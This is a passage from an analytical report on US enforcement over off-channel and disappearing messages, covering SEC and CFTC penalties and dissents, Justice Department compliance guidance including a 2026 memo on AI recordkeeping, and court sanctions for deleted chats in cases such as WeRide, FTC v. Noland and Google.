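Morgan Lewis concluded that penalties rose roughly with firm size but could find no formula behind them. In his speech, Wadhwa named the factors but gave neither their weights nor a starting figure from which the staff made deductions.

### What self-reporting was worth

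In February 2024, seven of the eight penalties ranged from $8 million, for U.S. Bancorp, to $16.5 million, for Northwestern Mutual. The eighth firm, Huntington, paid $1.25 million, which was 84% less than U.S. Bancorp and 92% less than Northwestern Mutual. In the SEC's *Sixteen Firms to Pay More Than $81 Million Combined* (2024), Grewal, the director of enforcement, attributed the difference to Huntington's "voluntary self-report and cooperation".

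Those percentages would measure the reward for self-reporting only if Huntington would otherwise have paid what the others paid, and there is no particular reason to think it would have. Wadhwa said the penalty also depended on size, scope and compliance effort, but the announcement doesn't give these for Huntington. It also doesn't give the penalty Huntington would have faced had it not reported itself. Huntington saved 69% if that penalty was $4 million, but only half if it was $2.5 million. Some of the saving was due to cooperation, which Wadhwa treated as a separate factor open to firms that had not reported themselves. Firms that look for off-channel messages also seem likely to have fewer of them.

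The August 2024 round shows that something other than self-reporting, most likely firm size, can bring a penalty below Huntington's. The SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024) lists three firms that reported themselves. Truist paid $5.5 million, Cetera $4.5 million and Hilltop $1.6 million. Two firms that had not self-reported paid less, with P. Schoenfeld Asset Management paying $1.25 million and Haitong's US brokerage $400,000.

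A fairer comparison might be between the brokerages of regional banks. Fifth Third and U.S. Bancorp paid $8 million each and Key paid $10 million, in different rounds and with no credit for self-reporting. Truist's $5.5 million is 31% to 45% less than those penalties. These brokerages aren't the same size either, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the true discount could be much smaller than 84%.

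The size of the discount matters to a firm that has found off-channel texts and is deciding whether to report them to the SEC. Reporting lowers the expected penalty if the chance that the SEC would have found the texts anyway is greater than the share of the penalty the firm would still have to pay. That chance must exceed 16% with an 84% discount, and 69% with a 31% discount. A firm that stays quiet may also never face a case, whereas Morgan Lewis warned that a self-report would almost certainly lead to an investigation and a public order.

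Still, firms that reported their own violations consistently paid less than others in the same round. Perella Weinberg paid $2.5 million while the others paid $8 million to $35 million (SEC, 2023), and in a separate round PJT Partners paid $600,000 while the others paid $4 million to $12 million. Self-reporting probably reduced the penalties, but nobody outside the SEC can say by how much.

### Two firms that paid nothing

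In September 2024 the SEC charged two self-reporters, Atom Investors and Qatalyst Partners, on consecutive days and fined neither.

In 2021, while answering an SEC subpoena about another party, the investment adviser Atom told the staff that it had failed to keep some of the messages they wanted. Senior managers were among those who had texted off-channel. Atom paid no penalty and did not have to hire a consultant. According to Morgan Lewis, it was also the only firm in the sweep to settle without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC cited Atom's self-report, cooperation and prompt remediation, but other self-reporters had done similar things and paid. The SEC also found that Atom's lost messages had limited the staff's ability to investigate the other matter fully, whereas many firms paid millions over texts that had only "likely" deprived the SEC of information.

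Qatalyst, a San Francisco broker-dealer, had been trying to prevent off-channel messages since 2008. The SEC's *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024) contains an unusually full account of a compliance program:

- It told staff as early as 2008 not to use unapproved apps, and repeated this in mandatory training at least once a year.
- From 2015 it required them to forward any off-channel message to the firm, and penalized delays.
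- In 2017 it gave them a way to text that kept the messages.
- In 2020 it required everyone to have a firm-issued device.
- Between 2012 and 2023 it censured and fined at least 17 people, at all levels of seniority.

Compliance staff also reviewed random samples of messages on the approved channels. After seeing the SEC's cases against other firms, Qatalyst investigated itself, found that a small number of people, including senior leaders, had been texting about business, and reported this in March 2024. The SEC imposed no penalty, but it censured the firm and required it to admit the facts. It also found that Qatalyst had failed to supervise its staff reasonably because it had not monitored them enough to ensure that its policies were "always being followed".

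### Peirce and Uyeda

Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the SEC's two Republican commissioners, responded to the Qatalyst settlement with a joint statement, which Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps* quotes at length. They objected mainly to the word "always", because the duty to supervise requires only reasonable supervision and they thought the SEC was now equating "reasonableness with perfection".

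The commissioners seem to be right about the wording. The SEC also put the finding more mildly, writing that Qatalyst had no system "reasonably expected to determine" whether everyone was following the policy. On that reading, Qatalyst was at fault for lacking a system, and a firm that had one could avoid a violation despite a few stray texts. But the SEC didn't describe such a system. Qatalyst was already checking its approved channels, so the obvious next step would have been to check employees' personal phones, and the commissioners asked how that would fit with employment and privacy law.

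They also objected that good faith did not protect a firm from being charged. The Qatalyst case supports this objection less clearly, because the SEC counted the firm's self-policing among its reasons for imposing no penalty. The SEC still publicly found that the firm had broken the law.

Peirce and Uyeda's last worry was that the campaign had no natural end. If the standard is perfect compliance and people go on making mistakes, the SEC can charge the same firms again each time it checks. They wrote that firms did not appear to have "an achievable path to compliance". They wanted the SEC to rewrite the rules with the industry, and suggested exempting texts that merely replaced "oral chatter". Radical Compliance sympathized but doubted that the SEC's Democratic majority would try, because recent Supreme Court decisions had made new rules easier to challenge, while most firms facing an enforcement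 case would settle.

Uyeda had made a broader argument a year earlier in London, in *Remarks to the 2023 Conference on SEC Regulation Outside the United States* (Uyeda, 2023). He called the penalties "astonishing", particularly because the SEC had identified no harm to investors, and asked for more openness about how it calculated them. He also quoted passages from two settled orders that described who had texted whom but not what they had written. One concerned a head of trading who had messaged at least 14 colleagues, and Uyeda asked whether those messages would be business records if they were about lunch.

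That is the old difficulty with "business as such", and the settlements did little to resolve it. Firms already knew that their managers shouldn't text, and they couldn't learn from the settlements which texts they had to keep. Uyeda's point doesn't show that anyone was wrongly charged, because the firms had admitted that at least some messages were covered, but it does weaken the idea that the industry learned from the cases what the rule meant.

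### The dissents at the CFTC

CFTC commissioner Caroline Pham objected on different grounds. In August 2024 she voted against a $3 million settlement with Cowen, a broker that had settled with the SEC over related conduct. According to Global Trading's *CFTC commissioner*, she said that the CFTC had reviewed only evidence given to the SEC, and that none of it showed that anyone registered to deal with Cowen's futures customers had broken a CFTC rule. She accused the agency of "piggybacking" on the SEC's investigation. In September she dissented from a settlement with Piper Sandler's hedging business. Her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Action* (Pham, 2024) repeated that there was no evidence of a CFTC violation and called the case "double-dipping".

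Her statement on Piper Sandler is only a paragraph long. Summer Mersinger, another commissioner, made the legal argument in her own dissent from the same settlement. Cowen and Piper Sandler were introducing brokers, which take customers' futures orders and pass them to another firm to carry out. Mersinger pointed out that Regulation 1.35 had never, in 86 years, required anyone to keep every record, only those connected to transactions. To prove a breach, the CFTC therefore had to show that the firm had lost a record of a kind the regulation lists, not just that its staff had texted about "business".

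Yet she found that most of the CFTC's orders used nearly the same sentence to explain the violation. It said that employees had widely used unapproved channels and the firm hadn't kept the messages, so the firm had failed to keep full records of its transactions. That conclusion follows only if some of the messages were about transactions. Some almost certainly were at a bank's swaps desk, but at a firm that dealt mainly in securities, all of them might have been the SEC's concern.

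Mersinger had voted for other off-channel cases and accepted that firms must keep their trading records, so she did not oppose the whole campaign. Her dissent is probably the strongest because it rests on the text of the rule. The firms' agreement to settle is weak evidence that the CFTC would have won, since a firm may reasonably pay $3 million to avoid a fight with its regulator.

### The officials' case for the penalties

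Wadhwa, by then acting director of enforcement, defended the campaign in a speech on November 6, 2024, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog published as *SEC Acting Enforcement Chief Speaks on Past Year's Achievements*. He argued that missing records thwart oversight and so harm investors. This only partly answers Uyeda, because the harm Wadhwa described was to investigations. He cited Atom, JPMorgan and Senvest, though in Senvest the SEC had found only that the firm "likely" deprived it of messages.

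Wadhwa also argued that the penalties had worked, because firms were improving their procedures and more of them were reporting themselves. Self-reporting did increase. One firm in the September 2023 round and one in the February 2024 round had reported themselves, compared with at least seven of those charged in August and September 2024. It is less certain that texting habits changed, since a firm may report because it fears a fine while its staff carry on much as before. Wadhwa gave no figures for how many business messages firms were now capturing. He acknowledged that no formal policy guaranteed a particular result for cooperating.

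CFTC officials had made the case for enforcement in August 2023, a year before the dissents over Cowen and Piper Sandler. Ian McGinley, the agency's director of enforcement, said in the CFTC's (2023) announcement that firms ignored these "core regulatory obligations" at their own peril. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, Johnson (2023) argued that records of trading messages help the agency find fraud and manipulation, and that moving client information onto unmonitored apps exposes it to theft. She considered the penalties appropriate because the conduct was longstanding and pervasive at some of the world's largest institutions, which had every means of preventing it. Investigators had looked only at samples of employees and found that most had broken the rules, so she thought they had seen the "tip of the iceberg".

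This argument is persuasive about the banks the CFTC had charged by then, but much less so about Qatalyst, which had punished its own offenders for a decade, or about a small introducing broker whose texts may have had nothing to do with futures. Johnson also considered the promised reforms at least as important as the fines. She said the CFTC should think hard about other ways to deter the practice, which was fairly close to the dissenters' position.

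### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for the campaign range from under $2 billion to nearly $3.6 billion, mostly because they run to different dates and some include only one of the two agencies.

| Tally | Date | Penalties | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa, in the speech published by the SEC | April 2024 | Just over $1.7 billion | SEC only; nearly 60 firms |
| Wadhwa, in CLS Blue Sky Blog | November 2024 | Over $2 billion | SEC only; more than 100 firms |
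| The SEC's later count | From fiscal 2022 | $2.3 billion | SEC only; 95 actions |
| CFTC | August 2023 | $1.091 billion | CFTC only; 18 institutions |
| Mersinger | September 2024 | Over $1.1 billion | CFTC only; more than 20 actions |

The SEC's $2.3 billion total is consistent with its announcements. JPMorgan's $125 million, the $1.11 billion from September 2022, the SEC rounds in the first table and Senvest's $6.5 million add up to about $2.23 billion. That leaves about $70 million for HSBC and Scotia Capital (which settled in May 2023), the rating agencies and the municipal advisors. There are fewer actions than firms because one action often covers several affiliates.

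The CFTC's $1.091 billion total excludes the $6 million that Wedbush paid on the day of the announcement. With that and the later penalties on Interactive Brokers, Oppenheimer and Cowen, the total rises to $1.121 billion, not counting Toronto-Dominion, Truist and Piper Sandler.

The two agencies together therefore collected at least $3.4 billion. Compliance Week puts the combined figure at nearly $3.6 billion, and the three uncounted CFTC penalties would account for some of the difference. Some of the rest may come from differences in which penalties are counted. HSBC, for example, settled CFTC charges of manipulative trading at about the same time as its record-keeping case. InvestmentNews' *Fines for Wall Street communications violations reach $2.5B* (2023) also combines the two agencies' fines, as of August 2023.

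Two other tallies do not clearly separate the SEC's penalties from the CFTC's. ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Crackdown a 'Cash Cow' for the SEC* (2024), whose title borrows Peirce's description of the campaign, attributes more than $3 billion to the SEC alone, well above the SEC's own count. Briz, Magee and Kernisky (2024), in *A Long Winter's Nap?*, report a similar sum and more than 100 entities charged under the securities laws. The number of entities matches the SEC's count, but the sum must include the CFTC's penalties.

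## Justice Department guidance on disappearing messages, 2017–2026

Since 2017 the Justice Department has used the prospect of leniency to influence how companies handle messaging apps. Unlike the SEC and the CFTC, it has no retention rule to enforce against, for example, a carmaker or a drug company.

### From a ban to "guidance and controls"

The Justice Department's first guidance on disappearing messages grew out of its work on foreign bribery. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. In November 2017, the department adopted an FCPA Corporate Enforcement Policy to encourage companies to turn themselves in. As Corporate Compliance Insights explains, a company that met the policy's conditions could presume that prosecutors would decline to charge it, which is called a declination. One condition was remediation, meaning the company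 had to fix what had gone wrong.

To get full credit for remediation, a company had to prohibit its employees from using "software that generates but does not appropriately retain business records or communications", according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins. On its face this was very strict, since a company that allowed a disappearing-message app lost full credit however good its reasons. But it was also easy to satisfy on paper, because a ban in the staff handbook that everyone ignored arguably counted as a prohibition.

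On March 8, 2019, the department dropped the ban. Companies now had to retain business records appropriately and forbid their improper deletion. The new text called for "appropriate guidance and controls" on personal communications and ephemeral platforms that undermined a company's ability to keep records or follow its own retention policy (Willkie, 2019). Cooley (2023) attributes the change to the department's recognition that many organizations had legitimate reasons to use these apps.

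Alston & Bird (2019) called the revision "largely semantic" and doubted that companies needed to change their plans, though it noted that using the apps no longer absolutely ruled out a declination. This assessment seems a little too dismissive, because a company whose customers insist on a particular app could now keep using it and still hope for full credit. But the new text didn't specify which controls would be enough.

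### The 2023 questions

In September 2022, the month of the SEC's first big round of settlements, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told the Criminal Division to study how the best companies handled messaging and to include its findings in the next edition of the ECCP, its guidance on compliance programs. Troutman describes the March 2023 edition as the result of that instruction. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revises Its Guidance on Corporate Compliance Programs* lists messaging as one of the edition's two major additions, along with the use of pay to discourage misconduct.

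Under the general standard in the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023), a messaging policy should suit the company's own risks and business needs. It should also ensure, "as appropriate and to the greatest extent possible", that business messages are "accessible and amenable to preservation by the company".

In the first phrase, "greatest extent possible" suggests capturing nearly everything, but "as appropriate" lets a company decide that some messages aren't worth the effort of keeping. "Amenable to preservation" is also a weaker standard than preservation. A company chat tool that deletes messages after 90 days would arguably qualify if an administrator could switch off the deletion when a subpoena arrived, but a Signal chat on a private phone with a one-day timer would not.

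Prosecutors then ask questions under three headings. The first, communication channels, is mostly factual. They ask which channels employees use, or are allowed to use, for business, and how and why this varies between countries and parts of the company. They also ask how the company preserves communications on each channel, which deletion settings each employee can choose, what the policy requires for those settings, and why the company chose this approach. The question about settings could embarrass a company that approved an app without noticing that employees controlled the deletion timer.

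Under policy environment, prosecutors look at the company's rules and the laws that limit them:

- What happens to the data when someone replaces a phone?
- Which privacy, security and employment laws restrict the company's access to business messages?
- If employees work on their own phones, what are the rules for keeping and reviewing the business messages on them, and what exceptions has the company allowed?
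- If employees are supposed to move messages from private phones into the company's systems, do they actually do it, and how does the company make them?

On risk management, prosecutors ask what happens to employees who refuse to hand over business messages, whether the company has ever exercised its right to see those messages, and whether it has disciplined anyone. They also ask whether the use of private phones or messaging apps has hampered the company's internal investigations or its responses to prosecutors and regulators. Finally, they ask whether the company's overall approach is reasonable given its needs and risks.

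The ECCP gives no model answers and describes its questions as neither a checklist nor a formula. When Kenneth Polite, then head of the Criminal Division, introduced the questions, he warned that if a company had not produced messages from these apps, prosecutors would "not accept that at face value", according to NAVEX, a compliance vendor. He said they would ask where the messages were stored and whether the company could access them, and that the answers might "very well affect the offer it receives".

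These questions appear in the part of the ECCP on investigating misconduct, so the department's main concern seems to be whether a company can find out what its own people did.

By 2023, the enforcement policy had also expanded to cover the Criminal Division generally, and its messaging clause, which an article on JD Supra quotes, was slightly wider. The clause now covered messaging applications of every kind, and any that "may undermine" record-keeping, while the 2019 text had covered platforms that "undermine" it.

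### Revisions since 2023

Foley's *Redline Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs March 2023 v. Sept. 2024* (2024) marks the changes between the two editions of the ECCP. The messaging passage is the same in both. The new material includes questions about AI, such as whether a company tests that its AI tools work as intended and how quickly it can correct their bad decisions. The September 2024 edition still appears to be current, since the department issued further AI guidance in December 2026 as a supplement to it.

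The Justice Department adopted new enforcement policies after the change of administration in 2025 but kept its expectations on messaging much the same. In May 2025 the Criminal Division simplified its self-disclosure rules, limited its use of outside monitors and added incentives for whistleblowers, as the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025) reported. Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities* found that the department still stressed the importance of the ECCP.

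In March 2026 the department issued its first enforcement policy for all its prosecutors, replacing the separate policies of its divisions and of the US attorneys' offices. Paul, Weiss reports that the standards for remediation are unchanged and include keeping business records. A summary on LexBlog mentions ephemeral messaging under remediation. According to A&O Shearman, the policy covers all corporate crime except antitrust. The antitrust authorities have had their own language on preserving chats since January 2024.

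A clause that began in foreign-bribery cases therefore now applies to other corporate crimes, such as defrauding a government health program. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reported on an October 2026 memo instructing prosecutors in the new division to follow the department's broader corporate enforcement policies. The department kept its expectations about messaging in the same year that the SEC disavowed its texting cases.

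### What a bad answer can cost

The ECCP tells prosecutors to use their assessment of a compliance program in deciding whether and how to charge the company, how much it should pay, and what it must do afterwards, such as accept an outside monitor. They assess the program as it was at the time of the crime and again when they decide on charges. A company that had no messaging policy when its staff paid a bribe can therefore still benefit from adopting a good one before the charging decision, although this won't recover lost messages.

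The largest effect could be on the charging decision. Under the 2026 policy, timely remediation is a condition for both a declination and a non-prosecution agreement, in which the department files no charges as long as the company keeps its promises. Since remediation includes retaining records, a company that reported itself and cooperated fully could in principle still lose its declination over messaging apps. Prosecutors have discretion, and the ECCP attaches no weight to any one answer, so a company can't calculate the risk in advance.

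Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* explains that companies whose self-report narrowly misses the requirements for a declination can now get 50% to 75% off their penalty. The May 2025 policy had fixed the reduction at 75%. A company facing a $20 million penalty would have paid $5 million under the 2025 policy and would now pay between $5 million and $10 million. A poor record on messaging is one factor that might push the penalty toward $10 million.

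WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* says the Criminal Division has used monitors more narrowly since May 2025, so a company with a weak compliance program is probably less likely to get one than it was in 2023.

### A sales team on WhatsApp

Suppose an American manufacturer sells pumps in a country where customers do business on WhatsApp. Its 40 salespeople there use their own phones. Some of the customers are state-owned water utilities, whose staff count as foreign officials under the FCPA, so bribery is an obvious risk. The company is considering three policies.

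| Policy | What the company would hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban WhatsApp, with no checks | Email only | Sales staff carry on using it |
| Allow WhatsApp on company accounts, with software that copies each message to an archive | Nearly all messages on those accounts | Cost, privacy, and the private phone in the other pocket |
| Allow WhatsApp, but require staff to forward business messages | Whatever staff choose to forward | The sender decides |

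The ban would fail as soon as a prosecutor asked which channels the staff use, because they use WhatsApp. The company would then have to explain why it had never disciplined anyone. It might be worse off than a company with no policy, since the ban shows that it knew about the problem. Under the 2017 wording, by contrast, the ban would have had the best claim to full credit. Bans can work if customers will accept another channel and the company checks that staff comply, but here the salespeople would lose orders by obeying.

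Capturing the messages gives a company the best answers to the questions in the ECCP. Prosecutors applying it expect practice to vary between countries for good reason, such as customers in one country using WhatsApp. A salesman who wants to arrange a bribe can still use his own phone, much as traders at Bank of America kept using theirs. The company would therefore need to check occasionally, perhaps by looking for archived conversations that break off with a suggestion to talk elsewhere.

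Forwarding is cheap and might suit a small office with little contact with officials. It preserves orders reasonably well but is a poor way to detect crime, because employees don't forward messages in which they offer bribes. The ECCP specifically asks whether staff follow such a rule, so the company should test whether they do. If the office took 600 orders in a quarter and staff forwarded conversations about only 45 of them, the rule isn't working. The SEC found Qatalyst's supervision inadequate even though the firm enforced its forwarding rule.

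Suppose a salesman agrees on WhatsApp to pay an official at one of the utilities through a distributor. With capture, the company might find the messages itself and report them before anyone else does, which would give it a chance of a declination. With forwarding, it would probably have the order but not the conversation about the payment. It could at least show prosecutors a rule it had enforced and tell them whose phone to look at. With the ban, it would depend on the salesman still having his phone and not having deleted anything.

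The ECCP does not rank these policies. For this manufacturer, capture looks best if local law allows it, followed by forwarding with regular checks. The unenforced ban is clearly the worst.

### Murphy's objection

The manufacturer could lawfully choose any of the three, and Joe Murphy, a longtime writer on corporate compliance, objects to the guidance for this reason. In *10 Reasons Why DOJ's Foray Into Ephemeral Messaging Is Misguided*, Murphy (2025) argues that American law requires financial firms to record their communications but imposes no such duty on everyone else. He accuses prosecutors of using compliance credit to extend those narrow rules to the whole economy, without legislation and without regard for the First Amendment. He argues that the pressure reaches churches, unions and political parties, because any organization might one day need to point to its compliance program.

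The credit is optional. A company that prosecutors never investigate never has to answer the questions, and one they do investigate can forgo the credit and defend itself like any other defendant. Prosecutors have wide discretion over leniency, and it seems fair for them to consider whether a company asking for it was able to find out what its own staff were doing.

That answer is legally correct, but a company has to choose its messaging policy years before it knows whether anyone will investigate it. In practice, a company that might ever want leniency has to comply now. Murphy's best evidence is an earlier policy under which the department made leniency depend on companies waiving attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential. Waiver was optional too, yet Congress reacted and, by his account, the department completely abandoned the policy. The comparison is imperfect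 because companies have an established legal right to privilege but no similar right to make their chats disappear.

The pressure also depends on how much companies value leniency. Steptoe points out that all the lenient outcomes are discretionary and that internal investigations regularly cost millions of dollars. A company that agrees may decide that the chance of leniency doesn't justify archiving every sales chat.

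Murphy also argues, less convincingly, that existing laws against obstructing investigations and concealing felonies are enough. If a sales team's chats were deleted automatically every night since long before anyone suspected a crime, the evidence is gone even though nobody may have obstructed anything. The guidance is meant to address that gap, though Murphy could fairly reply that closing it is Congress's job.

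He also sees no limit to the standard, and asks why prosecutors wouldn't demand recordings of Zoom calls or write-ups of in-person conversations. He quotes the words "to the greatest extent possible" but omits "as appropriate", which comes just before them. The standard covers only electronic data and communications, so it doesn't apply to in-person conversations. Video calls are a better example because they run on "communications platforms", which the ECCP mentions, and are easy to record. A company could sensibly argue that an unrecorded video call is no different from a phone call, but the ECCP doesn't settle the point.

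Murphy's practical complaints deserve more weight. Large archives are expensive, and the more a company keeps, the more a hacker can steal. He also predicts that policing how people talk will discredit compliance staff and distract them from real crime. He offers no evidence for this, but it's plausible at a company with little bribery risk and thousands of employees who text each other about shifts.

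### Employees' phones and foreign privacy law

An employee's private phone may hold messages about pumps alongside messages to a spouse or a doctor. A company needs the employee's cooperation to search it, and prosecutors seem to expect some employees to refuse, since the ECCP includes questions about those who do. The manufacturer could avoid much of this trouble by giving its salespeople work phones, or at least separate work accounts, and archiving only those. The archive would still contain messages from customers, who may not know that the company keeps copies.

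Foreign law may limit what the company can do. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, allows organizations to keep personal data only as long as they need it. The grounds it accepts for holding the data include a legal duty and the organization's legitimate interests, if the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh those interests. Murphy therefore goes too far when he argues that an ordinary company would have no legal defense under the GDPR for keeping its chats because no law requires it to. Preventing bribery is a respectable interest, but the company would have to show that it needed the messages it kept. That is easier to show for a sales team dealing with state-owned utilities than for the whole workforce, and for a two-year retention period than for an indefinite one.

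Under the ECCP, prosecutors are supposed to ask which privacy and employment laws restrict a company's access to messages, and Polite said they would also consider local law. A company that can identify a specific legal obstacle and explain what it did instead should be in a much better position than one that first mentions privacy after a subpoena. The guidance doesn't explain how prosecutors should weigh a foreign restriction against evidence they never received.

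### The AI memo of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, the department published guidance on compliance programs at companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI, which the administration now calls "Super Intelligence" (Department of Justice, 2026). The guidance therefore covers AI developers as well as their customers. Robinson (2026) reports that prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records reliably show what an AI system did and what people did around it, including their instructions, "decisions" and "warnings". They may ask, for example, whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

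The memo also covers "zero data retention", a setting under which an AI provider does not store prompts or its model's answers, with some exceptions. Prosecutors are to ask whether the setting was a reasonable choice given the risks of the particular use, and whether the company kept other evidence. The department has not told companies to avoid the setting. This resembles its approach to messaging since 2019, under which a company may use tools that delete messages but should be able to justify doing so.

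Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the memo's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Murphy's objection and the answer to it would apply here too.

The words "decisions" and "warnings" are relevant to AI developers. An engineer's message that a model isn't safe to release could well be such a warning. But prosecutors are to look at the company's records as a whole, so a careful memo written at the time of the decision might give a reliable account even if the related chats were gone. Robinson adds that it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that deleted data to comply with privacy law.

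## Courts and competition authorities on deleted chats, 2018–2026

A company that deletes its messages may get less leniency from prosecutors, but in a civil lawsuit it can lose the case. A rewritten Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took effect in December 2015 and gave federal courts a single standard for lost electronic evidence. Judges have applied it to disappearing messages at a self-driving car company, an alleged pyramid scheme and Google.

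### The questions under Rule 37(e)

Grimm (2015), introducing the amendment for the Federal Judicial Center, explains that the rule leaves in place the preservation duty that judges had already developed and specifies what a court must find before it punishes a breach. The text of the rule and its drafting committee's notes, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, amount to five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
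|---|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to preserve the information when it was lost? | Go on | No sanction |
| Did the party take reasonable steps to preserve it? | No sanction | Go on |
| Can further discovery restore or replace it? | No sanction | Go on |
| Did the loss harm the other side? | Measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm | No such measures |
| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of it? | The court may presume that the information was unfavorable, tell a jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment | None of these severe sanctions |

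On the first question, the committee warned judges against using hindsight to decide when litigation became foreseeable. Breaking another record-keeping rule also doesn't necessarily mean that a party had a duty to preserve the record for litigation. A broker-dealer that loses a text covered by Rule 17a-4 has breached an SEC rule, but it may have had no duty to preserve that text for a customer who sues two years later over something nobody foresaw.

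Reasonable steps to preserve messages need not be perfect. A judge can consider what the party could afford and how much experience it has with lawsuits. Routine deletion in good faith counts in the party's favor, but it may have to switch the deletion off once it expects a dispute. If a message survives in the recipient's mailbox, the court should order no further measures.

The last two questions, harm and intent, are alternatives. A judge who finds harm can, for example, exclude some of the offending party's evidence or let the jury hear about the loss. A judge who finds intent can impose harsher measures without a separate finding of harm, because someone who destroys evidence on purpose presumably expected it to help the other side. Carelessness isn't enough for an adverse inference, the presumption that the lost material was unfavorable to the party that lost it, because a message lost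 by accident might have helped either party.

*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, reports that before the rule changed, the federal appeals courts were split on whether negligence could justify an adverse inference, and several had held that it could. The new rule is more lenient toward a company that forgot about a deletion timer than toward one that chose the timer because of a lawsuit. Few people write down that they are destroying evidence, although some of the Bank of America traders came close, so courts usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence to tell the two apart.

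### A start-up that kept deleting

WeRide, a self-driving car company, removed its chief executive, Jing Wang, in January 2018. It later sued Wang and Kun Huang, its former head of hardware, along with their new company, AllRide, alleging that AllRide had used stolen source code. WeRide's main exhibit was an October 2018 video of AllRide's car. WeRide's expert said that such a young company could not have independently developed the capabilities the car showed.

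AllRide had set its email server to delete everything after 90 days, where the default was to keep messages for two years and then archive them. It said this saved a few hundred dollars a month. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2020) recounts what happened after WeRide sued in November 2018:

- AllRide left the 90-day setting on until about June 17, 2019, although in March the court had ordered it not to destroy relevant documents.
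- It deleted individual email accounts belonging to Wang and his wife, and wiped the laptops of two engineers who had left.
- In April 2019 Wang told the company that it had "better try" DingTalk, an app whose messages can disappear after reading. Nobody could recover the disappearing ones.
- AllRide discovered the mass deletion in June, but told the court only on the night before a hearing in August.

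From the accounts of 15 people, AllRide could collect only 85 to 582 emails a month for July 2018 to February 2019, compared with 4,116 to 8,328 a month for March to August 2019. The lost emails included weekly reports in which engineers listed the files they had worked on. Those reports would have been the obvious way to check whether the code AllRide handed over was the code in the car. The judge found that nobody could now tell whether AllRide had faked the code, and that WeRide could not fairly try its case.

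AllRide proposed telling jurors that they could, but need not, infer that the lost emails were unfavorable. The judge considered this far too mild and imposed terminating sanctions on AllRide and Wang, which meant deciding the case against them without a trial on the merits. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020) reported that the parties settled soon afterward.

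WeRide involved more than ephemeral messaging. The lost email hurt AllRide's case most, and the judge relied on AllRide's disobedience of a court order (under a separate part of Rule 37) as well as on Rule 37(e). DingTalk mattered mainly because AllRide adopted it after the order. A company that had used the same app all along and turned off the deletion timer when WeRide first threatened to sue would have been in a much stronger position.

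### Signal on the day after

The timing was even worse for the defendants in *FTC v. Noland*, a 2021 decision of the federal district court in Arizona. James Noland's business, Success By Health, sold coffee and supplements through a network of affiliates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered it a pyramid scheme and was secretly investigating it. In May 2019 Noland's bank accidentally disclosed an FTC subpoena to him. The next day he invited his leadership team to install Signal.

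Of the 7,507 messages in the team's WhatsApp group, all but two were sent on or before the day of the switch to Signal. Afterward the leaders told each other and their affiliates to use Signal, or an encrypted email service, for "anything sensitive". They continued after the FTC sued in January 2020 and the court ordered them to hand over their communications. In August 2020, the day before experts were to copy their phones, all four defendants deleted the Signal app.

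The defendants said they had adopted Signal because a former associate was hacking them, and had deleted it to protect the names of people who had donated to their legal defense. The judge believed neither explanation. If the messages had already auto-deleted, as the defendants claimed, the app held only contacts and call logs, which would not have identified the donors. He granted the FTC an adverse inference. The defendants objected that most of the evidence was public anyway, but because the judge had found intent, the FTC did not have to prove harm.

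The judge found that the duty to preserve evidence began on May 29, when the FTC asked Noland to suspend any routine destruction of documents, about two weeks after he learned of the subpoena. Noland had installed Signal before then, so by the judge's dating the installation did not breach that duty, but it became the best evidence of why the later messages disappeared. The exact date made little difference, because the defendants kept deleting messages for months after the FTC sued.

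Noland and WeRide were fairly easy cases because the defendants changed their behavior, or defied a court, after learning of the dispute. It is harder to judge a company that had been deleting chats for years and kept deleting them after a dispute began.

### Google's 24-hour chats

Google's internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. Google changed the policy in 2023 to preserve chats better, according to Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*. By then Google faced several antitrust cases in which the plaintiffs complained that it had let each employee decide what evidence to keep. Google denied mishandling evidence.

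Three federal judges considered the practice, and only one imposed a sanction.

| Judge | Subject of the case | Who decided liability | Response to the lost chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Donato | Google's app store | Jury | Told jurors they could infer that the chats were unfavorable |
| Amit Mehta | Search | Judge | No sanction |
| Leonie Brinkema | Advertising technology | Judge | No sanction |

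Donato found that the failure to preserve was intentional. In *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, Edelman quotes Donato's conclusion that a permissive instruction was a "reasonable and proportionate remedy". The judge in WeRide had rejected this kind of instruction as too weak. In December 2023 the jury found against Google, but a verdict gives no reasons, so it is impossible to say whether the missing chats contributed.

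In the search case, the Justice Department asked Mehta for much more. Its closing slides, Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2024), list four things it wanted:

- a presumption that the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google about the purpose and effect of its contracts;
- a presumption that Google's business justifications were pretexts;
- a presumption that Google had intended to maintain its monopoly;
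- a ban on Google arguing that a lack of evidence showed there had been nothing to find.

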